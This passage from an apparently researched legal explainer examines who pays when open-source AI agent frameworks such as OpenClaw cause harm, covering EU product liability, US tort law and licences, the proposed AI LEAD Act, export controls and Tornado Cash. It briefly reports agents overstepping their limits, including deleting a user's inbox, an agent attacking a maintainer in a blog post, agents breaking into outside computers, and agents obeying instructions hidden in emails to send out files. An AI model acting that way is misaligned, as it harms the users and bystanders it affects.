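A company that builds a language model into its agent is liable if a defect in the model makes the agent unsafe. A model on somebody else's server can count as a "related service" because the agent cannot work without it. The directive treats related services as components if they are within the manufacturer's control. The model's supplier can be liable alongside the company. MLex notes an exception for free and open-source models provided outside a commercial activity.

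Many frameworks instead let users connect a model of their own choice. Under recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it possible or recommending certain brands, so the model might not be the seller's component. The seller could still be liable, because it must allow for the foreseeable effects of products that people use with its own, and mistakes by language models are foreseeable. An agent that permanently deletes files because of one mistaken reply, without asking the user, could be defective whichever model produced the reply.

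The model supplier could answer that the fault lay in the agent's design. Both could be right, since Wang and colleagues found that security results varied between models and between products using the same model. If both are liable, the customer does not have to divide the blame between them.

### If the user gave the agent too much access

Giving an agent broad permissions doesn't prevent a claim if the seller could have foreseen it. Agents need access to be useful, and a seller that encourages customers to connect their email and files can hardly call it misuse when they do. Foreseeable use also includes some careless behaviour. A warning such as "AI can make mistakes" does not make an otherwise defective product safe.

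The user's own fault can still reduce or eliminate compensation. A customer who turns off a confirmation step and ignores repeated warnings has a weak claim. The European Law Institute warns that causation may be hard to establish when software only prompts a person to make a harmful decision. That problem doesn't arise when an agent acts alone, but if the agent shows a list of files and the user approves their deletion, the seller will argue that the user caused the loss. The outcome should depend on whether the list was clear enough for an ordinary person to notice the mistake.

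### If an attacker planted the instructions

If a product is defective, an attacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. It is difficult to determine whether an agent is defective because it follows instructions hidden in an email or web page.

A seller cannot rely on the development-risk defence by arguing that nobody knows how to prevent this completely. The defence covers only defects that nobody could have discovered, and this weakness is well known. The seller would have to argue instead that the public cannot expect complete protection. That is plausible for an unusually sophisticated attack, but much less so if the agent could send out private files without any check. It is also disputed whether courts may weigh the drawbacks of extra safety against its benefits. If courts may do so, sellers would have a stronger defence, because an agent that asks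 for approval at every step is safer but much less useful.

Even a successful claim would cover only the kinds of damage listed in the directive. If the attacker deletes private photographs, the owner may recover the cost of restoring them, but the owner cannot recover anything under the directive if the attacker only copies them.

### Sharing the cost

When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. The company that pays can then seek a contribution from the others under national law. This protects the victim if one of them is bankrupt or abroad, but the easiest company to sue may have to pay first.

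A manufacturer that uses a software component can agree not to reclaim compensation from the component's supplier if the supplier is a microenterprise or small enterprise. A small company that sells a fork to a larger one should ask for this agreement, although the victim can still sue the small company directly.

Neither a contract nor a licence can limit or exclude liability to the injured person. A company that sells MIT-licensed code therefore cannot rely on the licence's "as is" terms and liability disclaimer against a consumer's claim under the directive. The volunteer does not need the disclaimer there, because the directive already exempts non-commercial code. The disclaimer may still matter under other laws, including those in the United States.

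### The law the EU abandoned

In September 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. According to Wiggin's *EU AI Liability Directive*, the Commission reasoned that national fault rules were "not suited to handling liability claims for damage caused by AI-enabled products". The victim has to identify a wrongful act and show that it caused the damage, which is difficult if nobody can explain the system's behaviour. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* explains that the proposal would have allowed courts to order AI providers to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, to presume causation.

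The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because there was "no foreseeable agreement". Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement came just after US Vice-President JD Vance criticised EU regulation at a summit in Paris, but that the proposal's prospects were already poor. The formal notice followed on October 6, 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

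National fault law therefore still matters for everyone the Product Liability Directive leaves out. A business that has lost its files or a person who has lost money may be able to claim under it, but they must prove carelessness without the directive's presumptions. The European Law Institute suggests that breaking the AI Act could support a negligence claim. In principle, a volunteer or an individual operator could also be liable under fault law. A volunteer who publishes code in good faith and fixes flaws promptly should be hard to hold liable, but one who knowingly hides a dangerous flaw would have much less protection.

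### The invented chain

Suppose the company first sold its desktop product in Germany after December 8, 2026, the flaw was there from the start, and a private customer lost private files that had no backup. As the manufacturer, the company will very probably have to pay.

The timing of the loss, on day 45, makes little difference to this claim. The company's liability comes from the defect, not from its delay, so it could also be liable for a loss before day 0. For a loss that early, it could try to prove that nobody could have discovered the flaw, although the maintainer evidently did. That defence would fail for the day 45 loss, because by then the flaw was public and the company could still update the product.

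The company cannot blame the customer for not updating, because the loss came before the update was available on day 60. If the loss had happened on day 70 and the customer had ignored the update, a court could have reduced the compensation.

The customer still has to prove that the flaw deleted the files. The maintainer's fix doesn't prove this, and under the directive, the existence of a better version does not by itself make the old one defective. But a public advisory describing the same kind of deletion would be strong evidence, especially with the agent's logs. One customer's loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit, but others may have lost files through the same flaw. Recital 30 allows a court to treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective, which would suit identical copies of software well.

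The maintainer owes nothing under the directive, and neither does the foundation if it supplies the code outside a commercial activity. If the forker earns nothing from the fork, they are exempt too, and the company bears the whole cost. If the forker sold the fork to the company, the customer could sue either of them. Adopting the fix on day 20 would not excuse the forker for supplying defective code earlier. It would count in the forker's favour when the two divided the cost, because the company then left the fix unused for another 25 days before the loss. If the forker is a small enterprise and the company has waived its right to reclaim the money, the company bears the full cost of compensating the customer.

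The hosting firm owes nothing because its subscribers suffered no losses. If one of them had lost private files because of the same flaw, the firm would probably have been liable in the same way as the company.

If the customer were a business, the directive would not apply. The business would have to rely on its contract, which might limit the company's liability, or prove under national law that the company had been careless. Its best evidence of carelessness would be that a fix had been public for 45 days and in the fork for 25.

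## Does an "as is" licence protect developers from claims in the United States?

An "as is" licence usually protects developers from claims by people who received the software under it, but not from claims by other people the software harms. Against those claims, a volunteer has to rely on tort law, the mostly state-level rules on compensation for harm outside a contract. Tort law makes it hard to win a case against somebody who gave code away, but it gives much less protection to a company that sells a copy.

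### What the licences disclaim

OpenClaw uses the standard text in the Open Source Initiative's *The MIT License*. Under this licence, developers provide the software "as is", without any warranty, and the authors and copyright holders accept no liability for claims in contract, tort or otherwise.

Developers disclaim warranties because US sales law might otherwise imply them, as *The MIT License, Line by Line* (Mitchell, 2016) explains. Nearly every state has enacted a version of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales. Under it, merchants promise by default that their goods are of at least average quality, and sellers who know that a buyer is relying on them for a particular purpose promise that the goods suit it. Sellers can disclaim these promises, but the disclaimer must be conspicuous, and putting it in capital letters doesn't guarantee that it is. Lawyers still disagree about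 whether software counts as "goods" and whether a public licence is a contract.

A contract normally needs an exchange of value. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) quotes a federal appeals court that refused to presume open-source licences lack one just because nobody pays. Courts are warier of the clause that limits liability. Mitchell writes that they read such clauses narrowly and sometimes refuse to enforce them against consumers, especially if the wording is hard to find.

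The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License, Version 2.0* excludes contributors' liability "to You", meaning the person or company using the permissions in the licence. The exclusion does not apply where the law requires liability, for example for deliberate or grossly negligent acts.

### When a forker sells the code on new terms

Under the MIT licence, anyone who passes on a copy must include the original notice, so the disclaimer should reach every later user. A company can still charge for the software and add its own promises. If it sells a fork with a two-year warranty, the customer can enforce the warranty against the company but not against the original maintainer.

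The maintainer's disclaimer may not protect the company, because the MIT clause on liability covers only "authors or copyright holders", and a company that changed only the logo is arguably neither. The company needs its own terms, which a court will judge separately.

If the company removes the notice, it breaches the licence, and its customers may never see the maintainer's disclaimer. Mitchell complains that many web developers already leave such notices out. Customers of a hosted agent may not be licensees, because the MIT licence gives permission to people who obtain a copy, and subscribers to a website don't obtain one.

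The Apache licence also allows redistributors to use different terms for their own versions. Under section 9, they may sell a warranty or accept extra liability, but only on their own behalf, and they must cover any claims that other contributors face as a result. The MIT licence has no equivalent section. *Unlimited Indemnity for Unpaid Developers* (Mitchell, 2023) discusses the developer James Bottomley's idea of using section 9 to protect unpaid developers from new liability laws. The section would help less than the title suggests, because it covers only claims that arise from the redistributor accepting extra liability. A victim could still sue the maintainer for writing dangerous code, even if no redistributor had offered a warranty.

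### Why the licence does not bind strangers

Limits on liability protect a developer from lawsuits by licensees, as Mitchell points out, but a stranger has not agreed to the licence. Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer whom an OpenClaw agent attacked in a blog post, did not accept OpenClaw's licence by rejecting the agent's code. Someone who loses money because another person's agent sent a false message has not accepted it either.

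Bystanders can sometimes sue under product liability law too. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a ruling about a chatbot, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida noted that Florida allows these claims if the bystander's injury was foreseeable. It also described a Florida case in which a person hit by a Lyft driver blamed the design of Lyft's app for distracting the driver. The state court treated the app as a product, even though the driver, not the injured person, was using it.

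### Why volunteers are hard to sue

Someone who sues for negligence must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused the harm. In Florida, people owe a duty if their activity creates a general, foreseeable risk that they can control. A maintainer can foresee that an agent with access to files might delete the wrong ones, and controls the original code, but can't control a fork's settings or make a company install a fix. A court might therefore find a duty to write and repair the original code carefully, but would have more trouble finding a duty to protect users of every copy. Choi reports that scholars disagree about whether anyone can define "reasonable" care for software.

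Strict liability does not require carelessness, but it normally applies only to people in the business of selling the product. Florida has extended it to companies in the business of leasing products, but publishing code for free is much less like an ordinary sale than leasing is. A company that gives away an agent to attract subscribers has a weaker case for exemption than a hobbyist does.

Volunteers can lose some of this protection through their own conduct. In *What you ship might sue you*, slides from an OpenSSL conference, Pusey (2025) warns that a court could treat a project as commercial if a company funds or employs its maintainers. This could affect OpenClaw, because Red Hat and Tencent supply some of its maintainers. Claiming that software is "secure-by-design" might create a warranty, and promoting code for sensitive uses despite a known critical flaw might be negligent. OpenClaw's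 developers sensibly state that no "perfectly secure" setup exists.

Liability also depends on the kind of loss. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, writes that tort law generally does not make developers pay for economic injuries from bad code. If an agent makes a bad purchase or stops a business from working for a day, the victim usually needs a contract claim. Choi notes that some courts have made exceptions for data breaches. Deleted files are difficult to classify because a court could treat them as damaged property or as a purely financial loss.

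Musser criticises the many reform proposals that would make developers pay only for flaws that hackers exploit. Such a reform would not help someone whose agent deleted their files without any hacker's involvement.

Finally, the victim must prove that the maintainer's code caused the harm, although the fork, the company's settings, the language model and the user's instructions may all have contributed. A later change that the maintainer could not foresee may break the chain of causation. If a company ignored a published fix for weeks, the maintainer can argue that this neglect was the real cause. The records needed to establish what caused the harm may not exist. Li writes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that it was hard to reconstruct what happened when OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory.

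The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 limits the liability of people who volunteer for non-profit organisations. According to Choi, it does not protect the organisations. It could help an unpaid maintainer who works for a foundation, but probably not a hobbyist who works alone. In practice, hobbyists may be safer because they rarely have insurance or enough money to be worth suing.

### When somebody builds the framework into a product

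The component-supplier doctrine determines when the maker of a part is liable for harm from the finished product. Under the version the Florida federal court applied, a supplier is liable if either the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or the supplier substantially participated in integrating it into the product's design and the integration created the defect that caused the harm.

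Suppose a framework deletes files when it should only read them, and a company builds it into a desktop product. The framework is a defective component, so the doctrine does not protect its supplier. A volunteer could still avoid strict liability by showing that they were not in the business of selling the framework, but a forker who sold it to the company could not.

The result changes if the framework works as its maintainers intended. OpenClaw's maintainers intend each agent for one person. If a company sells it as a shared office assistant and one employee reads another's files, the company's design is at fault. The maintainers would be liable only if they had substantially participated in that design. Answering the company's questions on GitHub should not be enough. The Florida ruling cites a case in which a supplier designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn, and even that was not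 substantial participation in integrating the seats into the car.

Choi describes older cases that protect suppliers of standard, generally safe parts when somebody else adapts them for a special use. An agent framework fits this description only partly, because running commands and changing files are its ordinary functions. Some scholars would instead hold the component's supplier liable if it has more expertise and could prevent the error more easily. Choi thinks the upstream maintainer will often meet this test, because it knows the code best. That is plausible before a fix exists, but afterwards the company can usually prevent the error more easily, because it only has to test and install the fix.

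### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character Technologies' app, Character.AI. In May 2025, the court dismissed her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let the rest of the case proceed. At that stage the court had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so it did not decide whether anyone was liable.

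The court treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. Garcia had complained, for example, that the app did not check users' ages and that its characters imitated human mannerisms. By the same reasoning, someone could argue that an agent is defective because it deletes files without asking. It would be harder to bring a product claim over what an agent wrote in a blog post. At that early stage, the court also declined to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

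The court's reasoning about Google matters more for open source. Google could not be a component supplier merely because Character Technologies had used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had initially built the underlying model, contributed intellectual property and provided computing services that the app could not work without. The court held that these allegations were enough for the claim to proceed.

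Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting Character Technologies. For that claim, she needed to show that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing and substantially assisted it. Generic services would not have been enough, but the court accepted her allegation that Google had adapted its services to the company's needs.

This helps maintainers somewhat, because they offer the same code to everybody and often don't know who uses it. But the court was discussing similar technology, whereas a fork contains the maintainer's own code. A later court could decide that published code is a component even though published research is not. A maintainer who builds a custom version for one company would be in a weaker position than one who only publishes a release.

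Google disputed the ruling. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes a spokesperson as saying that Google had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it". No jury or appeals court resolved the disagreement. According to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, a court filing of January 7, 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the court then dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. Other judges may still find the 2025 ruling persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

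### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a federal product liability law for AI on September 29, 2025. The *AI LEAD Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) has no exemption for open-source software and would remove much of the protection that volunteers now have.

| Issue | Usual position now | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Free software | Strict liability normally applies only to commercial suppliers | Applies to anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system |
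| Purely financial loss | Usually needs a contract claim | Counts as harm, as does damage to reputation |
| "As is" terms | Often enforceable against licensees | Unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability |
| Later modification | May relieve the original supplier | Relieves the developer of strict liability only for harm that the modification alone caused |
| Developer who cannot be sued or cannot pay | The victim needs a separate claim against somebody else | The deployer may have to pay in the developer's place |

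The proposed AI LEAD Act would apply to any "person", including individuals, whether or not they earn money as developers, although the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary describes it as a way of "holding companies accountable for their choices". Its definition of an AI system includes tools that facilitate actions through any "algorithmic or computational methods", which seems broad enough to cover an agent framework without a model.

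A deployer (somebody who uses or operates a system) would be liable as a developer if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. But a change would count as a substantial modification only if the original developer had neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. The MIT licence authorises every modification, so a forker could argue that no change to MIT-licensed code is "substantial", and the original developer could lose the defence that somebody else's change caused the harm. The forker would probably still be a developer for having coded or produced the fork, but the original developer could share the liability. The senators can hardly have intended this, and they could fix it by treating a general licence to modify as different from approval of a particular change.

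A deployer that had to pay in a developer's place could reclaim the money from the developer. Foreign developers would also have to appoint a representative in the United States before making their systems available there. A multinational could do this easily, but a student in Vienna who publishes a framework on GitHub might not know about the rule. The Act would apply to lawsuits filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier, so developers could not avoid it by withdrawing old code.

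The bill has made little progress. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* shows it in the Senate Judiciary Committee, and PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it as "Introduced" in late August 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

States can also change their own liability rules. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law has no exemption for open-source developers. It creates no new duty, and defendants can still dispute causation or argue that someone else was at fault.

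### Has anybody sued over an open agent framework?

No US court seems to have decided whether the developers or redeployers of an open agent framework must pay for harm it caused. There is also no well-known enforcement action against them. Some claims may have settled privately or gone to arbitration.

The closest disputes involve companies' own AI systems. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports what politicians and lawyers think should be done after agents from OpenAI and other companies broke into outside organisations' computers. Their suggestions include civil lawsuits and action by the Federal Trade Commission, which can pursue unfair or deceptive business practices, but they disagree about whether existing law is adequate. Li describes a case against Workday, which supplies software for screening job applicants. In 2024, a court in California let the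 case proceed on the theory that both Workday and the employers using its software could be liable for discrimination.

A company that sells an OpenClaw-based recruitment agent could plausibly face a similar claim. A claim against OpenClaw's maintainers would be much harder to bring, because they don't offer the software for recruitment or deal with the employers.

### Should developers be liable for code they give away?

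Choi's *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (2026) makes the most detailed case for liability. Choi cites figures showing that up to 96% of commercial and government software contains open-source code, and most open-source projects are poorly maintained or abandoned. If upstream developers never have to pay damages for careless work, they have little legal incentive to improve, and victims may go uncompensated. Choi also argues that exempting open-source AI from liability revives the discredited idea that charities should be immune from lawsuits.

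Choi compares donated code to donated food and blood. Free food can make people just as ill as food they pay for, and US courts traditionally did not excuse donors just because they gave it away. Legislatures later protected donors from some claims, but usually kept liability for serious carelessness. Choi would do the same for code by requiring victims to prove gross or professional negligence, which is harder than proving ordinary negligence. Hosting platforms such as GitHub would have to make contributors more traceable, and purely academic publications would be exempt.

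The comparison works better for a project that distributes ready-to-run agents to the public than for one that publishes source code for other developers. Someone who receives a meal usually eats it as it is, while a company that receives source code can inspect it, change it and decide how much access the software gets. Code can also be copied without limit, so one free contribution could lead to claims from thousands of people the contributor has never heard of.

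Volunteers are understandably worried about liability. In *No good deed goes unpunished*, Boone, a British developer with 40 years of experience, fears that laws aimed at large corporations could also reach people who earn nothing from their software. Even a developer who would win in court might be unable to afford a lawyer, and could decide to stop publishing. A gross negligence rule would reduce successful claims, but it would not necessarily prevent claims that are expensive to defend.

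Choi uses the attack on XZ Utils, a compression tool included in almost all Linux systems, to show how dangerous bad open-source code can be. The tool's only maintainer, Lasse Collin, was an unpaid hobbyist. A contributor using a false name gradually earned his trust, while other accounts pressured him to hand over control. After Collin gave the contributor access to the code, the contributor added a hidden way into users' computers. Another volunteer discovered it before it spread widely. Liability would probably not have deterred an attacker whom nobody could identify. It might have made Collin more careful about handing over control, but it might also have made him abandon the project sooner. The case is better evidence for helping maintainers, or for tracing who controls important projects, than for suing maintainers.

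In contrast to Choi's approach, the 2023 US cybersecurity strategy aimed to make commercial vendors responsible instead of the open-source developers whose components they use. As in the EU debate, the main argument is that redeployers earn money from the code and control when customers receive a fix. Choi objects that vendors cannot realistically inspect everything they use. In a April 2024 Lawfare article, John Speed Meyers and Paul Gilbert also questioned the common view that open-source developers should have no legal responsibility, while accepting that it has some merit.

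Choi is right that a redeployer will miss some flaws, but it can still buy insurance, limit what its agent may do and install published fixes. Making the redeployer pay would give victims a solvent defendant without driving away volunteer developers. The case for suing upstream developers is strongest when they hide a dangerous flaw or knowingly mislead users, and negligence or fraud law may already cover that. Criminal law may also apply if the developers intend the harm.

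### The invented chain under US law

Suppose everyone in the chain is in the United States and the company included the maintainer's MIT notice in its desktop product. The customer's best claim is against the company and probably starts with their contract. If the company promised prompt security updates, waiting 60 days may have broken that promise. If its terms conspicuously exclude warranties and limit damages to the purchase price, the customer may receive little more than a refund.

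The customer could also sue for negligence, and the company's failure to use a public fix would again be good evidence of carelessness. But if the court treats the lost files as a purely financial loss, the claim will probably fail even if the company was careless. A strict liability claim would probably fail for the same reason. A private customer could therefore be much worse off than under the EU directive, which covers the destruction of private data and does not let companies exclude their liability. A business customer would face much the same obstacles in tort.

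The maintainer would almost certainly owe nothing. The customer received a copy with the disclaimer, the maintainer earned nothing, and the fix was available on day 0. The foundation is in a similar position unless it helped to design the company's product. If the forker gave the fork away, they have most of the same defences. If they sold it to the company, they are a commercial supplier of a defective component, and the customer could try to sue them too. The forker would argue that the company had their fix for 25 days and did not use it. The hosting firm owes nothing because its subscribers had no losses.

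The company would face a much stronger claim if the flaw had made an agent turn on the wrong device and flood a neighbour's home, because the neighbour would not have accepted the MIT licence or the company's terms, and water damage is clearly property damage.

If the AI LEAD Act became law before the customer sued, the lost files would count as harm either way, and the company's limit on damages would probably be unenforceable. The customer could also sue the maintainer. Publishing the fix on day 0 would not necessarily defeat a strict liability claim, because liability under the bill would depend on whether the software was defective when the developer distributed it.

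## Can publishing the code itself break the law?

Publishing an agent framework is usually legal. In the United States and the EU, software that anyone may download and pass on is mostly outside export controls, even if some of the people downloading it live in hostile countries. This exemption does not cover a closed product built from the same code, or private help for a customer the government has blacklisted.

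### What counts as "published"?

The main US rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. If software is "subject to the EAR", its supplier has to check what kind of software it is, which country it is going to, who will receive it and what they will use it for. Depending on the answers, the export may need a licence. A download from abroad can count as an export, and so can showing source code to a foreign national inside the United States.

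None of this applies to published software. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the eCFR, the official online edition of federal regulations, defines unclassified software as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. A framework on GitHub under the MIT licence meets the definition because the licence lets every recipient pass the code on.

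Charging money does not necessarily change this, since the definition includes subscriptions that anyone can buy. A project could sell its source code and stay outside the EAR as long as buyers were free to redistribute it, but selling the code would make the project a manufacturer under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA).

The government can withdraw the protection from particular kinds of code. Since 2020, the definition has excluded certain files for making guns if somebody posts them online in a form that a machine tool can use directly. Agent frameworks have no similar exclusion, but the government could add one.

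### The condition for encryption

Encryption software has its own rule, which matters because nearly every agent framework encrypts its web connections and many encrypt stored passwords. Published encryption software stays subject to the EAR unless its source code meets the conditions in BIS's *§ 742.15 Encryption items*. Public source code that uses standard encryption is now outside the EAR, and the publisher does not have to notify anyone. The compiled version is also outside the EAR if the matching source code is public.

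A publisher must still email the government if the code uses "non-standard cryptography". *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls Reporting Requirements* explains that this generally means proprietary or unpublished methods that no recognised standards body has approved. The email must include the code or its web address. The publisher does not need to report later changes at the same address, but must send another email if the code moves. A forker who republishes such code elsewhere should therefore send a separate notice.

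Until March 29, 2021, publishers had to send this email for all public encryption source code. BIS's *Export Administration Regulations* (2021) removed the requirement for standard encryption. The law firm Goodwin (2021) called the change a "subtle but important win for free speech".

The free-speech argument comes from two lawsuits of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program without a government licence. In 1999 a panel of the federal Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision.

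Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court did not decide whether the export rules he was challenging were unconstitutional, and it accepted that the government may have an interest in what the code can do when somebody runs it.

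BIS still relies on that second point, stating in its regulation that it controls encryption software because of its "functional capacity to encrypt information", not because of the ideas in it. Like encryption code, agent code is something people both read and run. A law against running an agent in a harmful way would be much easier to defend than one requiring a licence to publish a framework, which would face a serious constitutional challenge.

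### When a fork goes private

A forker can copy published code, change it and keep the new source code secret. According to BIS's *Encryption items NOT Subject to the EAR*, a product does not count as publicly available merely because it contains open-source code. If the product has encryption functions, it is a new item, and its supplier has to evaluate all of it.

Suppose an American company builds a desktop agent on a public framework and sells it as a compiled program whose licence forbids copying. The program uses only standard encryption, and the company wants to sell it in Brazil.

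The company has to classify the program. It probably belongs under 5D002, the entry for controlled encryption software, unless it is a mass-market product. A mass-market product is roughly one that anyone can buy through ordinary retail channels and install without much help, and whose encryption users cannot easily change. The company can often decide for itself whether its program qualifies. If it does, the program falls under a less restrictive entry, 5D992, and the company can usually sell it in Brazil without a licence. Since 2021, companies have also not had to report most mass-market products to BIS.

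If the company sells only to businesses and sets up the program for each of them, it may not qualify for the mass-market rule, but it could use an exception called ENC. BIS's *License Exception ENC* lets suppliers classify ordinary encryption products themselves, but they must submit a report every year unless BIS has classified the product. BIS's *Annual self-classification* describes the report as a spreadsheet that the company can email.

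The rules become stricter if a customer wants custom encryption or a copy of the private encryption source code, because the company would have to ask BIS to classify the product. After that, according to BIS, the exception would cover exports to a private company in Brazil, but exports to a Brazilian ministry would need a licence. Network penetration tools are in the same class, so a fork that specialises in breaking through companies' defences could fall under the stricter rules even if it began as a general assistant.

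In all of these versions, the company has to screen its customers. It generally cannot sell to Iran or North Korea, and it must check buyers against the government's lists of restricted organisations. It also has to watch for signs that a buyer wants the agent for a prohibited purpose, such as developing missiles.

Keeping the encryption source code private also affects who the company can hire. Under the ENC exception, it cannot show that code to nationals of the most heavily restricted countries. An Iranian engineer on a US work visa could read all of the public framework, but the company might need a licence before that engineer could work on its private fork.

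A closed product can sometimes fall outside the EAR again. BIS treats a free mass-market app as publicly available once its supplier has classified it properly, so a company that gives away its desktop agent may have little more to do to comply. The CRA is stricter about free apps that help sell something else.

Rebranding also matters less here than under the CRA. BIS (2017) explains in its encryption FAQ that a product it has classified does not need a new classification after a patch or name change, but may need one if its encryption changes.

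Export rules apply differently to a host that keeps the software on its own servers, because BIS has generally not treated remote use of a program as an export of it. The host still has to obey sanctions, which also cover services.

### The European exception

Regulation (EU) 2021/821 controls EU exports of "dual-use" items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. Its list of controlled items excludes software "in the public domain", which means software available without restrictions on passing it on. Copyright restrictions do not count under the regulation, so MIT-licensed code qualifies for the exclusion even though its author keeps the copyright.

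The exception also covers encryption. A maintainer in Berlin can publish a home-made encryption scheme without sending the email that American rules require for non-standard methods.

The two systems treat closed forks similarly. A European company that sells a closed version abroad must check the software for controlled encryption, though an exemption for mass-market products may apply. The EU can also require authorisation for technical assistance connected with weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. That rule exempts the transfer of information in the public domain, so it can cover private consulting for a missile programme but not a public tutorial.

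A foreign product can be subject to the American rules, the EAR, if it contains more than a small share of controlled American content. Published code should not count towards that share, because it is not subject to the EAR. But a German company that builds on an American company's closed fork may have to check both sets of rules.

### What publication does not excuse

A maintainer who lawfully publishes a framework can still break the law by helping someone use it. Section 744.6 of the EAR restricts the support Americans may give to certain weapons programmes and foreign military intelligence agencies, even if that support involves no controlled product. An American who helped a foreign missile laboratory install OpenClaw could therefore need a licence for the help, although the laboratory could have downloaded the code without one.

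Sanctions are separate from export controls. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of people and organisations that Americans may not do business with. The ban covers services as well as money and goods. Putting code on a public website is not normally a transaction with the people who download it. Selling a support contract to a sanctioned bank would be a transaction, and writing a feature at the bank's request could be one too. OFAC can impose a civil penalty on someone who did not know that a customer was on the list, so careful screening matters for small firms.

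Open-source projects have already had to respond to sanctions. In October 2024 the maintainers of the Linux kernel removed about a dozen Russian developers from the official list of maintainers, citing compliance requirements. Everyone, including the removed developers, could still download Linux. The legal risk came from working closely with people whose employers were under sanctions.

This matters for OpenClaw because it works with Chinese companies such as Tencent. The Pentagon added Tencent to a list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, but that list mainly restricts defence contracts. It does not freeze assets or ban exports, so the listing alone does not stop the foundation from accepting Tencent's help.

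The security company Qihoo 360 is a harder case, because BIS put it on the Entity List in 2020. Sending a listed organisation anything subject to the EAR can require a licence. 360's researchers can study OpenClaw's public code freely, and OpenClaw's maintainers can read the reports they send. But if the maintainers sent 360 an unpublished fix to test, they might need a licence, depending partly on how 360's research institute is related to the listed companies. The simplest way to avoid the problem is to send nothing until the fix is public, but then the researchers who found the flaw cannot check the fix in advance.

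### Attempts to control open models

Governments have been more interested in controlling AI models than the software around them. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. A framework usually contains no weights, so a rule about weights does not apply to its code.

The most ambitious US attempt was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which BIS issued in January 2025. Besides restricting advanced chips, it would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. It exempted published weights, as well as closed models trained with less computing power than the most powerful open model, since restricting them would achieve little if anyone could download something more powerful. BIS accepted that open models carried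 risks but judged that, for the time being, the benefits of publishing them were greater.

The rule never took full effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration called on the government to encourage open-source and open-weight AI.

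In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban the import and export of AI technology between the United States and China. Critics feared its broad wording would cover openly published models. The bill could plausibly have covered agent code too, because it was not limited to weights. It has not become law.

Later measures have mostly not restricted the publication of code. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes transparency duties on developers who train very large models, and publishing a framework does not by itself trigger those duties. In the same month, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government restrict remote use of controlled technology, such as advanced chips in a foreign data centre. The act would affect companies that host agents more than those who publish the code.

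An export rule for published agent code would be difficult to enforce. A ban on new American releases would stop Americans from publishing security fixes, while existing versions, forks and rewrites would remain available everywhere.

### Tornado Cash

The closest test of whether developers are accountable for software that other people run is Tornado Cash, a tool that hides the connection between the sender and recipient of a cryptocurrency payment. These payments are normally visible to everyone. Tornado Cash pools deposits from many users, who each receive a secret key and can later withdraw the same amount to a different account. Its developers published the code and uploaded it in 2019 to Ethereum, a network of computers that runs such programs automatically. In 2020 they gave up their ability to change at least twenty of the Tornado Cash programs, including the ones that run the pools,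 through a procedure in which more than 1,100 users took part.

Some users wanted privacy for ordinary reasons. Tyler Almeida, for example, wanted to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers. But North Korean hackers also used the pools to launder stolen money, and in August 2022 OFAC put Tornado Cash, including the programs that nobody could change, on its sanctions list. Almeida and five other users sued.

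The Fifth Circuit appeals court ruled for the users on November 26, 2024. The sanctions law lets the president block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. Willett (2024) explains for the court in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that property is something a person can own, and an owner must have at least some control over it. Nobody could alter the pool programs, remove them or keep anyone from using them. The sanctions had not even stopped the North Koreans from withdrawing their money.

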